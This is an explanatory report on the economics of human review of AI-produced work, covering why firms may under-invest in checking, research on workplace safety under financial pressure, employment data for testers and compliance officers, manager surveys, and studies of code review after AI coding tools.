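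Exceptions may well take longer, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. The reviewer gets only hard cases, has less practice, and may have to start over if the software passes on just an error message. In another illustration, the paper assumes a firm with 140 full-time reviewers, where people still handle about 23% of cases after automation. The firm then needs between 44 and 169 people, depending on how long the exceptions take and how much checking and upkeep the system needs. These figures rest on chosen assumptions, but they show why the share of cases automated is a poor guide to the number of jobs lost.

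An AI system's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, humans had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The difference may come from how well each system's warning signs identify its mistakes.

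Upkeep, like the fixed cost of checking software, adds the most time per review when volume is low. In an example from *The Last Human Gate*, a team spends 120 hours a month on five reviews of a certain type. After automation, the team spends about 108 hours on exceptions, checks and corrections and 66 on upkeep, for a total of about 174. With 95 reviews a month and the same upkeep, automation would save about 7% of the hours.

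## Why a firm may cut more review than it should

When an AI reviewer checked the reports first, the human check after it saved the firm $5.60 a report and cost $8, so the firm dropped the human check. The $5.60 includes only the private loss, which is the $500 of harm each escaped error does to the firm. Suppose each escaped error also does $1,500 of harm to other people, called the external loss. The full harm is then $2,000 per error, and the human check was preventing $22.40 of harm a report.

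The manager who decides about review may not count even the firm's full loss. Perhaps only $250 of the $500 shows up in that manager's budget, as refunds and rework, while the rest is business lost when customers quietly leave a year later.

| Losses counted | Loss per escaped error | Value of a human check with no AI reviewer | Value of a human check after an AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the manager's budget | $250 | $7.00 | $2.80 |
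| All of the firm's | $500 | $14.00 | $5.60 |
| Everyone's | $2,000 | $56.00 | $22.40 |

The human check costs $8 in both cases. Without an AI reviewer, a manager who looks only at their own budget will cut the check even though it earns the firm $6 a report after that cost. This is a mistake by the firm's own standards, and better records could correct it. With an AI reviewer, the firm gains $2.40 a report by cutting the human check, while other people lose $16.80. Better records would not change that decision, because the firm has correctly calculated its own gain.

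### Savings that show and losses that do not

Suppose the firm with 12,000 reports a quarter and no AI reviewer cuts its human checks. It saves $96,000 in payroll in the first quarter. Another 336 errors go uncaught and cost the firm $168,000, but only $84,000 of this reaches the manager's budget. The manager therefore reports a saving of $12,000 in a quarter when the firm lost $72,000 overall. In this example, the manager would keep the check only if at least 57% of the firm's loss from errors appeared in their budget.

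Rare failures are even harder to see. A review team might cost $120,000 a year and prevent a $5 million failure that would otherwise have a 4% chance of happening each year. The team would prevent an average of $200,000 in losses a year. But a manager who cuts it and changes jobs after three years has an 88% chance of leaving before the failure happens, and can claim $360,000 in savings.

Buying AI can create the same imbalance. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on the costs of AI in software development, observes that companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for the capacity to check the results. It compares this to a factory that adds machines at the start of the line without adding inspectors further down.

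Rewards can make this worse, as the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991. In their model, an employee divides effort between tasks, some of which are much easier for the employer to measure than others. A stronger reward for the tasks that are easier to measure draws effort away from the others, so the employer may do better with weak rewards or a fixed salary.

Suppose the reviewers earn a bonus for each report they clear, so they cut their checks from ten minutes to five, and their catch rate falls from 70% to 40%. The cost of a check falls from $8 to $4 and its value falls from $14 to $8. The firm can measure the drop in cost but probably not the drop in value. Its productivity figures double, while its gain per report falls from $6 to $4.

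Holmström and Milgrom also found that a firm can do better by putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. This is another argument for a dedicated reviewer. A programmer whose manager counts finished features has a reason to rush the checking, while a separate reviewer has that reason only if someone counts reviews. The problem is smaller where the firm can measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, for example by planting known errors.

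*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes how such cuts can become permanent. In its model, a firm's performance depends on the time people spend working and on the capability of the process, which builds up slowly and wears away without maintenance. If people skip maintenance, training or documentation, they have more time to work straight away, but capability declines only later, so output rises before it falls. Once it falls, staff are further behind and have even less time for maintenance.

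Managers can misread the early gains. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager demands more output, and each worker finds two extra hours a week by taking fewer breaks and four by dropping improvement work. The manager sees six more hours of production, concludes that the workers had been slacking, and so overestimates the true gain from pressure threefold. When quality suffers months or years later, nobody connects it with the manager's decision.

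The argument fits some reviewers better than others. Repenning and Sterman treat rework as something a firm has to keep paying for, and prefer removing the causes of defects. A reviewer who only corrects errors is doing rework, but one who also reports recurring errors helps improve the process, and a firm that cuts that job will be slower to notice what it lost. Their evidence comes from more than a dozen case studies, supported by simulations, so it explains how firms fall into this trap better than it shows how many do.

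### What happens to safety when money is tight

Direct evidence on review budgets is scarce, but workplace safety is a useful comparison. Firms pay for safety partly through supervision, monitoring and audits, and the benefits come late and are hard to see. Companies generally do not track what they spend on safety, but many must record injuries, so researchers can test whether workplaces become more dangerous when their owners are under financial pressure.

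To study pressure from the stock market, Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met analysts' earnings forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share with companies that missed them or beat them by more. Companies in the narrow group are the most likely to have taken special steps to reach the target. The study used US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) injury records for 868 firms from 2002 to 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The median workplace in the narrow group had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 in the others.

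Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12% in their summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Within the narrow group, injuries were higher where firms had cut discretionary spending and where each employee produced more, which suggests both less spending on safety and a faster pace of work. However, discretionary spending is a broad accounting category, so the study could not show whether firms had cut supervisors, training or something unrelated to safety.

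The link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raise a firm's insurance costs more, and among firms with many government contracts. Caskey and Ozel think these conditions make the cost of injuries harder for managers to overlook. But higher insurance costs and lost contracts also make injuries more expensive, so the result would make sense even if managers had never overlooked that cost.

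In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied firms that were short of money by matching US Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data for 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 firms. Within the same workplace, a typical (one standard deviation) increase in the owner's debt relative to its assets was followed by 5.6% more injuries the next year, and 6.5% more injuries serious enough to cause a missed day of work. Injuries rose after debt did, not before, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt. Cash flow was not linked to injuries once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself.

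The researchers therefore studied three events that changed some firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety, and compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

| Event | Effect on cash flow | Estimated change in injuries for a typical change in cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax break on profits brought back from abroad | Up | 8.7% fewer | The size of the windfall is an estimate |
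| Debt falling due in the 2008 credit crisis | Down | 11.9% more | The two groups differed beforehand |
| Oil price changes, in the non-oil workplaces of oil companies | Up when prices rose | 8.4% fewer | Only 19 affected firms |

Each of the three tests has problems, but they affected largely different firms and point the same way. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a typical increase in a firm's injury rate was associated with a 6.1% fall in its market value the next year, or very roughly $99,000 for each additional injury. If the injuries caused that fall, some of the missing safety spending might have paid for itself. But badly run firms may have both more injuries and lower values. A firm that cannot borrow may also have to turn down spending it knows would be profitable, so a decision that loses money is not necessarily careless.

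Some of the earlier work that Cohn and Wardlaw cite is closer to product review. Airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals, and firms with more debt were more likely to recall products. One earlier study instead found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt, but it used a small sample and counted violations rather than injuries.

Later studies have mostly tested other kinds of pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety worsened after firms broke their loan conditions and lenders gained more control over them. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2023 study in which injuries were 10% higher at firms targeted by short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. It also describes a 2020 study in which safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought public companies, which then no longer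 had quarterly forecasts to meet.

Financial attention doesn't always harm safety, however. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at firms that more analysts followed, perhaps because analysts also ask about safety. Firms can also neglect safety for reasons other than a shortage of money. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries at US metal mines rose substantially when metal prices did, because time spent on safety then cost more in lost production. Price changes that gave a mine more cash without raising that cost reduced injuries. A firm whose AI tools have suddenly made output cheap and plentiful may resemble a mine in a boom, with plenty of money for checks but a strong reason not to wait for them.

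### When other people bear the loss

In all these cases the firm bears some of the harm. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed in 1997 what happens when it can save money at somebody else's expense, using private prisons as their example. A government can write a contract that sets the price and many of the conditions, but it cannot fully specify how well the guards are trained or how they use their judgment. A contractor who hires cheaper guards keeps the saving. If e is the money spent on finding ways to cut costs, c(e) the resulting saving and b(e) the resulting loss of quality, the contractor continues until

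c′(e) = 1

whereas the best point for everyone together is where

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

The contractor cuts costs too far because the quality lost, b(e), does not reduce its profit and so is missing from the first equation. A public manager keeps little of the gain from cutting costs or improving the service, and so has less reason to do either. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny concluded that the case for public provision is strongest when cost cuts can do serious damage that a contract cannot rule out.

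Review is easy to cut in this way because a contract can require a person to look at every report, but it is much harder to specify how carefully. The seller can therefore meet the contract with nominal review. If the $1,500 external loss falls on the customer, the customer would gain $16.80 from a real check, and the seller needs only $2.40 more a report to provide one. Both would benefit from a price in between, and they could agree on one if the customer could verify that the check took place.

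Nobody can make that bargain on behalf of people outside the contract, such as an investor who relies on a report somebody else bought. Firms under pressure seem to shift harm onto outsiders. UCLA Anderson Review cites a 2022 study in which US firms close to their earnings targets released 15% more toxic substances than firms far above or below theirs.

### Cheap automation and slow verification

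Catalini and colleagues argue that AI will greatly increase the amount of work for which firms face this choice. They line up all the tasks in the economy by how hard they are to automate, from i = 0 to i = 1. The cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result are

c_A = i / K and c_H = w × t / S

K stands for computing power and the knowledge that AI can use, and w is a person's wage. S is the reviewer's experience, and t is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. A long wait makes verification expensive even if the checking itself is quick, because someone has to be responsible for the work until the result is known. A task is worth automating if the cost of automating it, c_A, is less than w. It is worth verifying if the cost of verifying it, c_H, is less than B, the most the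 firm is willing to spend on verification.

Suppose AI is the cheaper option for half of all tasks, verification is affordable for half, and the two properties are independent. Then a quarter of all tasks are cheaper to automate but too expensive to verify. If K doubles, AI becomes the cheaper option for every task. Verification is still affordable for only half, so the share of tasks that are cheaper to automate but too expensive to verify rises to half.

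Much of this result is built into the equations. Computing power enters the cost of automation but not the cost of human verification, so more computing power can only widen the gap. Catalini and colleagues allow for AI that verifies AI, but they assume that its errors overlap heavily with those of the AI it checks. The main model also takes wages and B as given, and assumes that firms use AI wherever it is cheaper than people, whether or not anyone can afford to verify the work. The paper proves that these assumptions lead to a growing amount of unverified work, but it has no data of its own on how large that amount is.

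An extension explains why a firm may cut too much review. The firm weighs the cost of verification against what it loses when harmful work gets through, whether in compensation, insurance or reputation. As that loss approaches zero, leaving all work unchecked becomes rational for the firm. In the running example, the firm pays $500 of the $2,000 harm, or 25%, but it would have to pay about 36% before it kept the human check.

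Catalini and colleagues add that verification by one firm helps others, because it produces tools, precedents and knowledge about how AI fails. A firm that pays for all of its checking but receives only part of the benefit will check too little, even if it pays for every error it makes. They only sketch this argument and leave the rest for a later version, but it rests on standard reasoning about externalities.

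### Where future reviewers come from

A firm that automates junior work may also be using up its supply of reviewers. In the model, people gain the experience to judge work by doing it. Experience grows with the time people spend on routine tasks (T_m) and in deliberate practice (T_sim), and a share d of it fades each year. In the long run it settles at

S = (T_m + T_sim) / d

If routine work falls by 60% and nobody adds practice to replace it, experience eventually falls by 60% too, and verification costs two and a half times as much. This happens slowly. If 10% of experience fades each year and pay stays the same, the $8 check would cost about $10.50 after five years, $12.90 after ten and eventually $20. A check worth $14 would cost more than it is worth after about twelve and a half years. By then, few people would connect the higher cost to the decision to stop hiring juniors.

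When a firm trains fewer juniors, the loss falls partly on the firm and partly on everyone else. A firm may later need the juniors it trains as reviewers, but they can also leave for a competitor that paid nothing to train them. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave the training to others.

Catalini and colleagues cite two findings as consistent with their argument. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, and surgical trainees had to find unofficial ways to learn once robots took over part of the work. Neither finding shows that today's juniors will become worse reviewers. The formula also leaves out any experience people gain from reviewing, although a junior who checks AI drafts beside an expert presumably learns something. If people learn nearly as much from checking work as from doing it, most of the predicted decline disappears.

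Firms could replace the lost work with simulated practice, and AI may make good simulations cheaper. In the model, firms would have to replace every lost hour to keep experience constant. Catalini and colleagues also see a limit to this remedy, because they think AI could take over any task that people can simulate perfectly. MIT Sloan reports that Catalini's advice includes bringing people back into the process when needed, which assumes that capable people will still be available.

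Good reviewers may also help to replace themselves, because each correction they make can become training data for the next AI system. According to Catalini and colleagues, experts as a group might gain by withholding their knowledge, but each has a reason to sell it before someone else does. A firm could therefore employ more reviewers for a while so that it needs fewer later.

### What might stop firms from cutting too deeply

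In the example, the human check costs the firm only $2.40 more per report than it is worth to the firm. The firm will keep the check if something raises its value by that much, and the market could do this in several ways.

Damage to its reputation is the simplest way an error could cost the firm more. The firm would keep the check if each escaped error cost it $714 instead of $500, and a few lost customers could easily make up the difference. But customers have to discover the error and trace it to the firm. They will usually notice a wrong invoice, but they may never find out that a flawed risk assessment led to a bad decision three years later. Catalini and colleagues worry most about these slow cases.

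Customers may also pay extra for checked work. Catalini and colleagues expect a premium for work with trustworthy records of who or what produced and approved it. Without such records, buyers cannot tell careful sellers from careless ones and will pay both the same, which drives the careful ones out of the market. The argument is plausible, but they do not estimate the size of the premium.

Insurers can turn a rare future loss into a regular bill that managers see now. Workplace insurance gives some support for this. Among the firms under earnings pressure in Caskey and Ozel's study, injury rates were 4.8% lower in states with high premiums for workers' injuries, UCLA Anderson Review reports. This modest difference comes from a market with many claims and decades of records. An insurer covering a new AI system has much less data. If it charges the same premium whether or not anyone checks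 the work, the insurance weakens the firm's reason to check. Catalini and colleagues expect some AI companies to take on the risk themselves and sell guaranteed results, which would give the seller a direct interest in good review.

Finally, firms can change their minds, as Ford did. A reversal suggests that the firm had cut too much by its own standards, or that conditions had changed. It does little for people outside the firm, whose losses the firm may never learn of. Reversals also take time. The firm that saved $1 a report by dropping its checks forgoes more than $450,000 a quarter once its error rate rises from 2% to 6%. If it needs two quarters to notice and rehire, it loses as much as it saved in six and a half years without the checks. If such a rise is likely more than once every six and a half years, the firm should keep its reviewers, even though each check loses a dollar while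 the error rate is 2%.

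## What employment and firm data show

If AI makes human checking more valuable, firms should be hiring more checkers, or at least keeping them while they cut other staff. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that in experiments people's work shifts towards verification, but that the shift is barely visible in labour-market data. One reason is that few datasets separate people who check work from those who produce it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes some of the best available figures. It counts the jobs in about 800 occupations, a few of which consist mainly of review, and projects each ten years ahead.

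### Official counts and projections

The latest BLS projections, published in August in *Employment Projections* (2026), cover 2025 to 2035. The table's figures for individual occupations come from three BLS career guides: *Quality Control Inspectors*, *Compliance Officers* and *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Change | Median pay, May 2025 |
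|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control inspectors | 602,000 | 617,200 | +2.5% | $48,570 |
| Compliance officers | 436,400 | 453,100 | +3.8% | $80,730 |
| Software testers | 187,600 | 198,200 | +5.7% | $104,300 |
| All occupations | 170.3 million | 176.2 million | +3.5% | $50,980 |

BLS projects that employment in the three checking occupations combined will grow by 3.5%, the same rate as total employment.

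BLS projects that the number of software developers will grow by 10%, faster than the number of testers who check their work. In factories, it expects the number of inspectors to grow slightly, but no growth in the group of production occupations they belong to.

Jobs checking text are also projected to decline less than jobs typing it. Word processors and typists top BLS's *Fastest declining occupations*, with a projected fall of 34%, while proofreaders are not among the 30 occupations listed. *Proofreaders and Copy Markers*, a careers page that repeats official figures, gives 12,000 proofreading jobs in 2024 and a projected 11,900 in 2034.

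Even these small numbers are hard to interpret. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* counted only 5,490 proofreaders because it leaves out the self-employed, who seem to make up more than half of the occupation. If a publisher cuts review by no longer sending them work, payroll data don't change because no employee has lost a job. The official definition of a proofreader also excludes anyone whose main duty is editing, so the count misses much of the correcting done in publishing.

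Compliance officers are only partly reviewers. They audit and investigate, but they also write policies, train staff and advise managers. About 35% of them work for government, where the pressure to cut costs may differ from that in firms. BLS expects demand for them to come from the need to comply with laws and regulations.

BLS expects better technology to reduce demand for inspectors in some places. A three-dimensional scanner, for example, shortens the time needed to measure a part. BLS also describes factories where cameras do the inspecting and the inspectors check the equipment, review its output and test products at random. These workers keep the same job title, though software now examines most of the products. BLS thinks many products will still need human inspectors, including those tested for taste, texture or performance.

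A firm can also shrink an inspection team by not replacing inspectors who leave, and those losses would not appear in a count of layoffs. BLS projects about 66,700 openings for inspectors each year but only about 1,500 additional jobs, so nearly all the openings would come from people retiring or moving to other work. Each year's openings equal roughly a tenth of all inspectors, so a typical factory that stopped filling them could lose close to a third of its inspectors in three years.

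### Testers and compliance officers since 2023

The table compares the BLS projections that start from 2023 with the latest ones, which gives some idea of what has happened since AI tools spread through offices.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2023 | Jobs in 2025 | Earlier projection for 2033 | Latest projection for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software testers | 205,000 | 187,600 | 229,200 | 198,200 |
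| Software developers | 1,692,100 | 1,717,800 | 1,995,700 | 1,892,600 |
| Compliance officers | 403,900 | 436,400 | 425,800 | 453,100 |

The number of testers fell by 8.5% in two years, while the number of developers rose by 1.5%. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* lists 201,700 testers for 2024, which means most of the fall came in the second year. BLS has also lowered its projection of ten-year growth in tester jobs, from 12% starting in 2023 to 10% starting in 2024 and 6% starting in 2025.

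These editions do not form a matched series, so some of the change may come from revisions to the estimates. But if the fall is real, it counts against the idea that testers become more valuable when code becomes easier to produce. There were about 12.1 testers for every 100 developers in 2023 and 10.9 in 2025. If AI has increased the amount of code each developer produces, the number of testers has fallen even further relative to the amount of code. As a hypothetical example, if each developer produced 50% more code in 2025 than in 2023, there would be 7.3 testers in 2025 for the amount of code that 100 developers wrote in 2023.

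The fall doesn't prove that firms test less, though, because developers may have taken over the work. BLS lists testing among their duties, and it describes similar changes in neighbouring occupations. Its list of factors behind the 2024–34 projections includes developers and similar staff taking over more of network administrators' work, and firms merging database administrators' tasks into other jobs.

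The number of compliance officers, by contrast, rose by 8%, compared with 1.4% for all occupations, and by 2025 it had passed the level BLS had projected for 2033. This is the best evidence in these figures that a checking job can grow while AI spreads. But it is weak evidence that AI caused the growth, because new regulation would have the same effect. The additional officers may also be writing policies rather than doing reviews.

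Within two years, BLS's projections proved too high for testers and too low for compliance officers, which is a reason not to rely heavily on them for 2035. If the number of testers kept falling at its 2023 to 2025 rate, there would be about 120,000 in 2035, compared with the 198,200 that BLS projects. Neither number is a safe forecast, and the gap between them depends almost entirely on whether the recent fall continues.

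### What BLS assumes about AI

BLS generally projects past relationships forward and then adjusts for new developments. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that BLS makes these adjustments conservatively, where there is convincing evidence for a change, and that uncertainty about the effects of AI remains very high. An earlier BLS article (2025) states that its methods "are not designed to capture extremely rapid technological change." The projection of modest growth for testers therefore rests partly on the assumption that technology will change at its usual pace.

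Where BLS did adjust for AI, the results for checking jobs were mixed. Claims examiners decide whether an insurance claim is valid and how much to pay. In its 2024–34 list, BLS expected software and AI to automate much of the work of claims adjusters, examiners and investigators. BLS now projects that employment in this group, together with appraisers, will fall 6% from 2025 to 2035.

Financial examiners, who check that banks and similar institutions follow the law, had a much better outlook. BLS projected that their employment would grow 21% from 2023 to 2033, and its next edition still expected financial institutions to hire more of them as they put more resources into regulatory compliance. Both occupations check documents for problems, but banks have to satisfy a regulator, while insurers can decide for themselves how many people review a claim.

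The 2024–34 list contains no specific factor for testers or compliance officers, so that edition's projections don't include a judgment that AI would make testers more or less necessary. BLS did list rising demand for software as a reason for firms to employ more developers.

### Measures of AI exposure and use

Because employment data are slow, researchers often score each occupation's exposure to AI. The BLS ranking, published in August 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, combines five existing measures. Three are theoretical. Two of these are based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, and the third on whether AI applications relate to the abilities a job requires. The other two use records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

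BLS ranked every occupation on each measure. It then took the median rank for the three theoretical measures and for the two usage measures, and used an algorithm to sort the occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. The highest group has 206 occupations, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. Web developers and customer service representatives are both in that group, but BLS expects the number of web developers to grow by nearly 4% and the number of customer service representatives to fall by 5%.

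BLS warns that exposure is not a forecast of job losses. All five measures treat an occupation as a collection of independent tasks or abilities, a weakness that Gans and Goldfarb criticise. The measures therefore cannot show whether checking becomes more or less valuable when AI takes over production. The theoretical measures also assume AI no better than the AI available in mid-2023.

The usage records are newer, but they also don't reliably show how much people review. Anthropic's measure gives more weight to tasks that people mostly hand over to Claude than to tasks they work through with it. This is useful for studying delegation, but the records leave out any checking done outside the conversation. Someone who has Claude write a report and then spends an hour comparing it with the company's accounts can leave the same record as someone who sends it straight to a customer. Review within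 a conversation can also be hard to identify, because a person who asks Claude to improve a draft three times may be checking it carefully or may only dislike the style.

The records also don't show who is doing the checking. BLS notes that the usage measures do not capture whether workers in a given occupation used AI on the job. If developers ask Claude to test their code, that counts as AI use in testing even though no tester was involved.

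### Young workers and experienced ones

General studies of AI and employment mostly compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, or younger workers with older ones. The age comparisons are relevant here because review usually requires experience. If firms were replacing junior staff with AI and having senior staff check its work, demand for junior staff should fall while demand for senior staff holds steady or rises.

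Rost and Stephany's (2026) review, *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, reports that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a substantial fall in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers. Other researchers found declines among young workers in Sweden. Westby and colleagues found that junior software vacancies fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release, and that the remaining junior jobs required more experience and problem-solving.

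Other studies make the role of AI less clear. Jobs exposed to AI also tend to be jobs people can do from home, so a fall in junior hiring could have more to do with remote work than with AI. Lambert and Schindler found that the link with AI weakened when they also accounted for remote work. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found a negative but statistically insignificant link between AI exposure and employment among workers aged 20 to 29, after accounting for remote work and the recession. Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US graduates.

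A study of job postings in 110 economies by Ando and colleagues found that, after ChatGPT appeared, postings fell in occupations more exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones. The fall was not significantly larger for junior vacancies than for senior ones. If firms had a growing need for senior people to check AI, one would expect senior vacancies to have held up better than junior ones.

Rost and Stephany set out four ways in which AI could reduce demand for juniors:

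- It could make each junior so productive that a firm needs fewer of them.
- It could take over the simple tasks that juniors usually do.
- It could lead firms to give juniors harder work, including evaluation, and so to hire only those who can already do it.
- It could let experienced staff supervise AI instead of supervising juniors.

Review becomes a larger part of somebody's job in the last two cases, but none of the cases requires the firm to create a review role. Suppose an experienced analyst spends ten hours a week checking the work of four juniors. The firm then gives most of the drafting to AI and keeps one junior, and the analyst's checking doubles to 20 hours a week. Payroll data would show three fewer junior jobs and no change in the analyst's job, just as they would if the analyst's checking had fallen to two hours.

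The age pattern is therefore weak evidence about review, even if AI caused it. Firms may be keeping experienced people because they can judge AI's work, because they deal with clients, or because dismissing them is expensive.

### What managers say about oversight

Rost and Stephany also asked managers directly, by adding an experiment to a regular survey of German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes software, media and professional services. The survey went to 11,748 firms between June and August 2026, and 1,435 of them were in the final sample. About 73% of respondents in an earlier round were chief executives or board members, so most respondents in this one could probably make hiring decisions.

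Each manager read that the firm needed more long-term capacity for work usually done by entry-level staff. A randomly chosen half read that the work was standardised, such as maintaining data or answering routine enquiries. The others read that it required judgment and knowledge of context, such as preparing individual recommendations. Managers then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring someone, and how important it would be for a person to review the AI's results critically.

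Managers seem to regard human review as important for almost anything AI produces. In answers from 1,205 firms, the importance of human review averaged 4.32 out of 5 even for standardised work. Complexity raised it by only 0.15 points, partly because the rating was already near the maximum. The average likelihood of using AI instead of hiring was 3.21 for standardised work and 0.54 points lower for complex work.

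That is strong support, but the managers committed to nothing by expressing it. The question did not specify who would do the review, how long it would take or what else the firm would have to give up. In the report-writing example, a manager could sincerely call review very important and still cancel a check that costs $8 and saves $7.

Firms that used more kinds of AI were more willing to use AI instead of hiring, and they also rated human review slightly higher. These are correlations, since the experiment did not vary how much AI a firm used. But they are consistent with managers wanting AI to do the work and expecting existing staff to check the results, in which case review would survive as a task in other people's jobs.

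### Hiring plans when revenue falls

Before reading the scenario, most of the managers said they expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Less hiring | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| More hiring | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Before collecting the data, Rost and Stephany predicted that managers would expect to increase hiring of experienced staff, partly because somebody would have to oversee the AI. Instead, managers expected to reduce it, though by less than they would reduce hiring of juniors. This counts against the view that the need for oversight will by itself create many new jobs for experts. However, the percentages count firms rather than jobs, so a few firms with large hiring plans could outweigh many that expect to hire slightly less.

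The answers also varied with firms' revenue. Among firms whose revenue had fallen in the last quarter and which expected it to fall again, 41.9% expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither a sustained fall nor sustained growth. For experienced staff, the shares were 41% and 22.6%. Managers of shrinking firms were thus almost as likely to expect less hiring of experienced staff as of entry-level staff, while the gap in the comparison group was about six percentage points.

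Only about 130 to 140 firms were in this position, and Rost and Stephany had not planned the comparison in advance. Falling revenue may also accompany other problems that make firms hire less, although the question was specifically about the effect of AI. Still, the result resembles the pattern in workplace safety, where firms under financial pressure tend to cut spending that everyone calls important.

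The managers' rating of 4.32 and the fall in US testing jobs are too loosely comparable to show that firms don't do what their managers say. The managers run German firms, most of which do not produce software, and the scenario concerned entry-level office work. Both findings can also be true, since a firm may dismiss its testers and still have developers review everything the AI writes. Neither BLS nor the survey records review hours, catch rates or stopped releases, which would show whether developers did that review.

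## Software testing and code review

Software firms keep more records of how work is checked than most employers do, because their programming tools log every proposed change, who approved it and when. Researchers can use these logs to measure how the amount of review changes when AI writes the code, but they can rarely tell from them how carefully reviewers read it.

Testers and code reviewers do most of this checking. A tester runs the program, tries to make it fail and reports what went wrong. Many testers also write automated tests, which run the program and compare its output with the expected result. A code reviewer reads a colleague's change before it becomes part of the product. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the author submits the change as a pull request, and a colleague can approve it, ask for corrections or reject it.

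Review is a dedicated tester's job, while code review is usually only one of an engineer's duties. But code reviewers often have more power to stop work. Many firms' systems block code changes until a colleague approves them, while a tester may only be able to report a bug and leave a manager to decide whether to release the product anyway.

### Testers before AI

Firms began to cut testers long before AI could write useful code. In 2014 Microsoft cut many dedicated testers from its Windows group, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it often made sense for developers to test their own work. Yahoo dropped its quality assurance team about a year later. Its executives told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that errors had fallen, partly because engineers had automated the checks that people used to do.

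Replacing manual testing with automated tests can make economic sense. Once a developer has written an automated test, running it on every later code change costs almost nothing. A firm that runs a website can also undo a bad change within minutes, so each error that testing misses costs it less.

Errors in an operating system on people's own computers are harder to undo. In October 2018 Microsoft paused a Windows 10 update that had deleted some users' files. Volunteers trying out early versions had reported missing files, but their reports did not stop the release. Critics blamed Microsoft's cuts to its testing staff, though Windows had serious bugs before the cuts too. The evidence on how such cuts affect quality consists mostly of anecdotes like this one and firms' accounts of their own success.

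### How much more there is to review

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Most of the adopters started using it between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers measured how the gap between the two groups changed after adoption.

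Cursor raised the number of lines added to three to five times the expected level in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from software that scans code for likely problems rose by 30% and stayed high. Code complexity rose by 42% in the main results, although the figure in the paper's discussion is 25%.

Most of the extra warnings appeared because the projects had more code. Cursor therefore seems to have increased the amount of code to check more than the share of code that was faulty. But the code was still about 9% more complex than in comparable projects without Cursor, which probably makes it slower to review.

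The extra complexity and warnings also slowed later work, but not enough to explain why the early gain vanished. Hao He and colleagues estimate that cancelling the gain would take roughly a threefold increase in complexity or a fivefold increase in warnings. They think some developers also became frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

The paper calls quality assurance a major bottleneck, but bases this on the state of the code and does not measure review itself. The median project had three contributors, and at least a quarter had no more than one, which left many projects with few or no people to review the extra code. A firm with mandatory approval might have caught more of the problems, or released the code more slowly.

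*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines who reviews code. In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an early AI coding assistant that officially supported only some programming languages. The study covers Microsoft's open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. It compares contributors who worked in supported languages with those who worked in others, before and after the release.

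Among less active contributors, those who had previously contributed the least submitted 17.7% more pull requests. The most active developers, whom the paper calls core contributors, reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer code changes of their own. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more rework. Xu and colleagues conclude that AI's productivity gains may hide a growing burden on a shrinking pool of experts.

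The evidence for that burden is fairly weak, because the rise in reviewing was only marginally statistically significant. The rise is also too small to explain the fall in coding by itself. Suppose a core developer spends 10 hours a week reviewing and 20 hours writing code. If each review takes as long as before, reviewing 6.5% more takes another 39 minutes, but writing 19% less frees almost four hours. Either each review became much slower, or most of the fall had another cause.

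In 2021, Copilot mainly suggested code while a person typed, but newer agents can write a whole pull request. Watanabe and colleagues, cited in He et al., studied 567 pull requests generated by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that projects accepted 83.8% of them. The acceptance rate is a poor measure of defects, because a reviewer may reject a sound change that nobody needs or approve a faulty one.

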